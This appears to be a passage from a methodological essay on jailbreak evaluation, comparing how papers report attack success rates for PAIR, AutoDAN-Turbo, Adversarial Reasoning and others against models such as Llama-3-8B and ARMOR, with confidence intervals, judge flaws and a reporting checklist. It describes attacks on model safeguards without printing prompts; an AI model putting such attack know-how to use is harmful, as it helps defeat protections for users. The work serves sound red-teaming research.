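PAIR's results on Llama-3-8B illustrate how many conditions can differ between two papers.

| | AutoDAN-Turbo paper | Adversarial Reasoning paper |
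|---|---|---|
| ASR | 16.6% | 66% or 20%, depending on the attacker |
| Attacker model | Possibly Gemma-7B | Mixtral-8x7B (66%) or Vicuna-13B (20%) |
| Requests | 400 from HarmBench | 50 of HarmBench's standard requests |
| Tries | No gain from 20 to 125 queries per request | Probably 15 rounds, instead of PAIR's usual 3 |
| Judging | HarmBench's classifier | The same classifier with altered instructions, then a check by hand |

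Differences in judging are unlikely to explain the gap. Sabbaghi and colleagues changed the classifier's instructions to put more weight on detail and then removed false positives by hand, which should both have lowered their figure. The number of tries probably mattered little too, since PAIR gained nothing from extra queries in the first paper and very little from extra rounds on Llama-2-7B in the second. Easier requests could explain part of the gap, but PAIR succeeded on only 20% of the same 50 requests when Vicuna wrote the prompts.

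The remaining possible explanation is the attacker model. In the second paper, replacing Vicuna with Mixtral as the attacker raised PAIR's successes from 10 to 33. But the attacker may not explain the gap between the papers. One table in the AutoDAN-Turbo paper lists Gemma-7B as the attacker, though this may refer only to the AutoDAN-Turbo method. If PAIR's attacker in that paper was as strong as Mixtral, something else must explain the low result.

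PAIR's success rate varies even within the AutoDAN-Turbo paper. Liu and colleagues report 13.8% on Llama-2-7B and 6.9% on Llama-2-70B in their main results, but 9.3% and 14.5% in their wider comparison of attacks. With 400 requests, the difference on Llama-2-70B is too large to attribute to chance.

Whether AutoDAN-Turbo or PAIR looks stronger depends on which of the two papers one uses. On Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN-Turbo leads PAIR by 46 percentage points in its own paper and trails it by four in the other. On R2D2, it leads by 35 points in one and trails by 14 in the other.

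### Where the AutoDAN-Turbo figures came from

Sabbaghi and colleagues write in a footnote that they could not reproduce AutoDAN-Turbo with its official code. The attacker model did not produce the expected outputs, even after they replaced Llama-3-70B with Mixtral. Yet their results table lists attack success rates for AutoDAN-Turbo of 36% on Llama-2-7B, 62% on Llama-3-8B and 84% on R2D2.

The corresponding figures in the AutoDAN-Turbo paper by Liu and colleagues are 36.6%, 62.6% and 83.4%. In a test with 50 requests, every rate is a multiple of two percentage points, and each of the three listed rates is the multiple closest to the published one. If the team had run the attack on 50 requests and it had worked exactly as well as published, the chance of getting the closest multiple all three times would be under 1%. The listed rates therefore probably come from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper, although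 this is an inference.

If so, that column mixes different conditions. AutoDAN-Turbo's published rates come from 400 requests, while the other attacks in the table were tested on 50. The attacker models also differed: Gemma-7B produced the first and third figures and Llama-3-70B the second, while PAIR, TAP and Adversarial Reasoning all used Mixtral. The table is then poor evidence that Adversarial Reasoning is stronger than AutoDAN-Turbo, though its comparisons with PAIR and TAP remain sound.

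AutoDAN-Turbo can work, despite the failed reproduction. The ARMOR team later ran it with Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker, and it succeeded on 48 of 50 requests against the ordinary Qwen model. But three members of that team had helped design the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could get it to run.

### What 50 requests can show

Even a perfect judge leaves the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of requests. For *n* requests and an observed rate *p*, one standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, runs between the two values of

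[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. If researchers repeated a test many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for rates near zero. For two successes in 50, it gives a lower limit of −1.4%.

| Successes | ASR | 95% interval |
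|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 2 of 50 | 4% | 1% to 13% |
| 22 of 50 | 44% | 31% to 58% |
| 33 of 50 | 66% | 52% to 78% |
| 176 of 400 | 44% | 39% to 49% |

The 44% in the third row is Adversarial Reasoning's success rate against Llama-3-8B with representation rerouting. The true rate could be a third or a half. The first row applies to the reasoning models that refused all 50 plain requests in the ARMOR tests. Their true compliance rate could still be several per cent.

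These intervals assume that the requests are a random sample of those that matter and that each adds new information. Near-duplicate requests make the real uncertainty larger, and AdvBench has many of them. The intervals also leave out the judge's errors and the luck in a search, which might succeed on one run and fail on the next.

### Which of ARMOR's rankings survive

Zhao and colleagues report in an appendix that they tested ARMOR under the two adaptive attacks with 50 requests from AdvBench. A score of 0.04 therefore means two attacks succeeded, and one misjudged answer would change that score by half.

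ARMOR's lead over the other models is nonetheless too large to be chance. Under AutoDAN-Turbo, 14 attacks succeeded against its closest competitor, STAIR after DPO, and two succeeded against ARMOR. Since every model faced the same 50 requests, the right test counts only the requests on which two models differed. The published totals don't identify those requests, but they limit the possibilities. If STAIR also failed on both of the requests that ARMOR failed on, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 tests. If STAIR failed on neither, it would arise about once in 240. Under Adversarial Reasoning the gap was wider, at 26 to four.

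Some other differences are also statistically significant. Under AutoDAN-Turbo, the ordinary Qwen model did worse than every reasoning model. Under Adversarial Reasoning, 33 attacks succeeded against o1 and 44 against STAR-1, a difference that is significant at the 5% level regardless of how many prompts both models failed on.

The results don't support ranking o1 against o3-mini, which were three requests apart under one attack and four under the other, in opposite directions. ARMOR and its faster version, ARMOR-Think, are also indistinguishable. STAIR after DPO was ahead of o1 by eight requests under one attack and seven under the other. Whether that lead is convincing or could easily be chance depends on how many requests both models failed on, which the totals don't show.

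Nine models make 36 pairs for each attack. Even if all nine were equally robust, one or two pairs would be expected to differ at the 5% level, so an isolated difference may be due to chance. ARMOR beat all seven models from other developers under both attacks, so its lead is not an isolated difference. Whether those attacks suited ARMOR's unusual way of answering remains in doubt, and the statistics cannot settle it.

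### A success may not be a useful answer

Under HarmBench's rule, code can count as a success even if it does not run. Sabbaghi and colleagues used a version of the judge's instructions that keeps this rule, though it also calls for a "detailed and accurate response". The judge is a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B that reads the request and the answer. It has no correct answer to compare with and does not run the code, so it can reward an answer that looks right but would not work.

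The choice of judge may also change which attacks appear to have produced anything harmful. In Liu and colleagues' results on Gemini Pro, TAP succeeded on 57.4% of requests by HarmBench's standard, while the transferred GCG strings succeeded on only 14.7%. The two attacks' average StrongREJECT scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were nearly the same, at 0.19 and 0.16.

GCG's average StrongREJECT score was higher than 0.147, the average it would have had if StrongREJECT had given full marks to every answer that HarmBench counted as a success and zero to the rest. If both scored the same answers, StrongREJECT must have given some credit to answers that HarmBench counted as failures. The same is true of PAP on Llama-2-7B, which had an ASR of 5.6% and an average score of 0.10. The estimate of 0.43 for the average quality of AutoDAN-Turbo's successes assumed that failures scored zero, so it is an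 upper limit if some of them scored more.

Sabbaghi and colleagues observed that after a few refusals, PAIR tends to drift from the original request towards one the target model will answer. A judge that doesn't compare the answer with the original request may count this as a success.

Measuring accuracy directly requires questions with known answers, so *The Jailbreak Tax* and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used harmless mathematics and biology questions. In the first study, a Llama model lost most of its accuracy under PAIR, but in the second, most jailbreaks reduced the strongest Claude model's accuracy very little. Accuracy on harmless questions is only a proxy for accuracy on harmful ones, but these results suggest that the same attack success rate can come with a large loss of accuracy on a weak model and a small loss on a strong one.

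The share of requests that yield a correct harmful answer is the attack success rate (ASR) multiplied by the share of successful answers that are correct. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests and 20% of its successful answers are correct, it yields a correct answer to 12% of requests. If another attack succeeds on 15% of requests and 90% of its successful answers are correct, it yields a correct answer to 13.5%. The first attack has four times the ASR but yields slightly fewer correct answers, and its user also has to work out which answers are wrong.

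### What a fair comparison must report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities are comparable, check that complying with each request would be harmful, and report the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. They found that many papers define the attack success rate ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out how it was calculated.

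For jailbreaks, the cases above suggest a more specific list:

- the requests, how the researchers chose them, and whether the attack had already practised on them;
- the attacker model, and what it could see of the target, including probabilities, reasoning and filters;
- the number of tries per request, with the same number of plain, repeated requests as a baseline;
- the judge's exact instructions, and its error rates on a hand-labelled sample from each target and attack;
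- the number of successes and the number of requests, with an interval;
- some measure of whether the successful answers are correct;
- the source of any figure the researchers did not produce themselves.

Most of these details fit in a sentence or a table. The most useful addition would be a log of every attempt, with the model's answer and the judge's verdict. Other researchers could then recalculate the success rate for a different number of tries, apply a better judge to the same answers, and see which requests two models handled differently.
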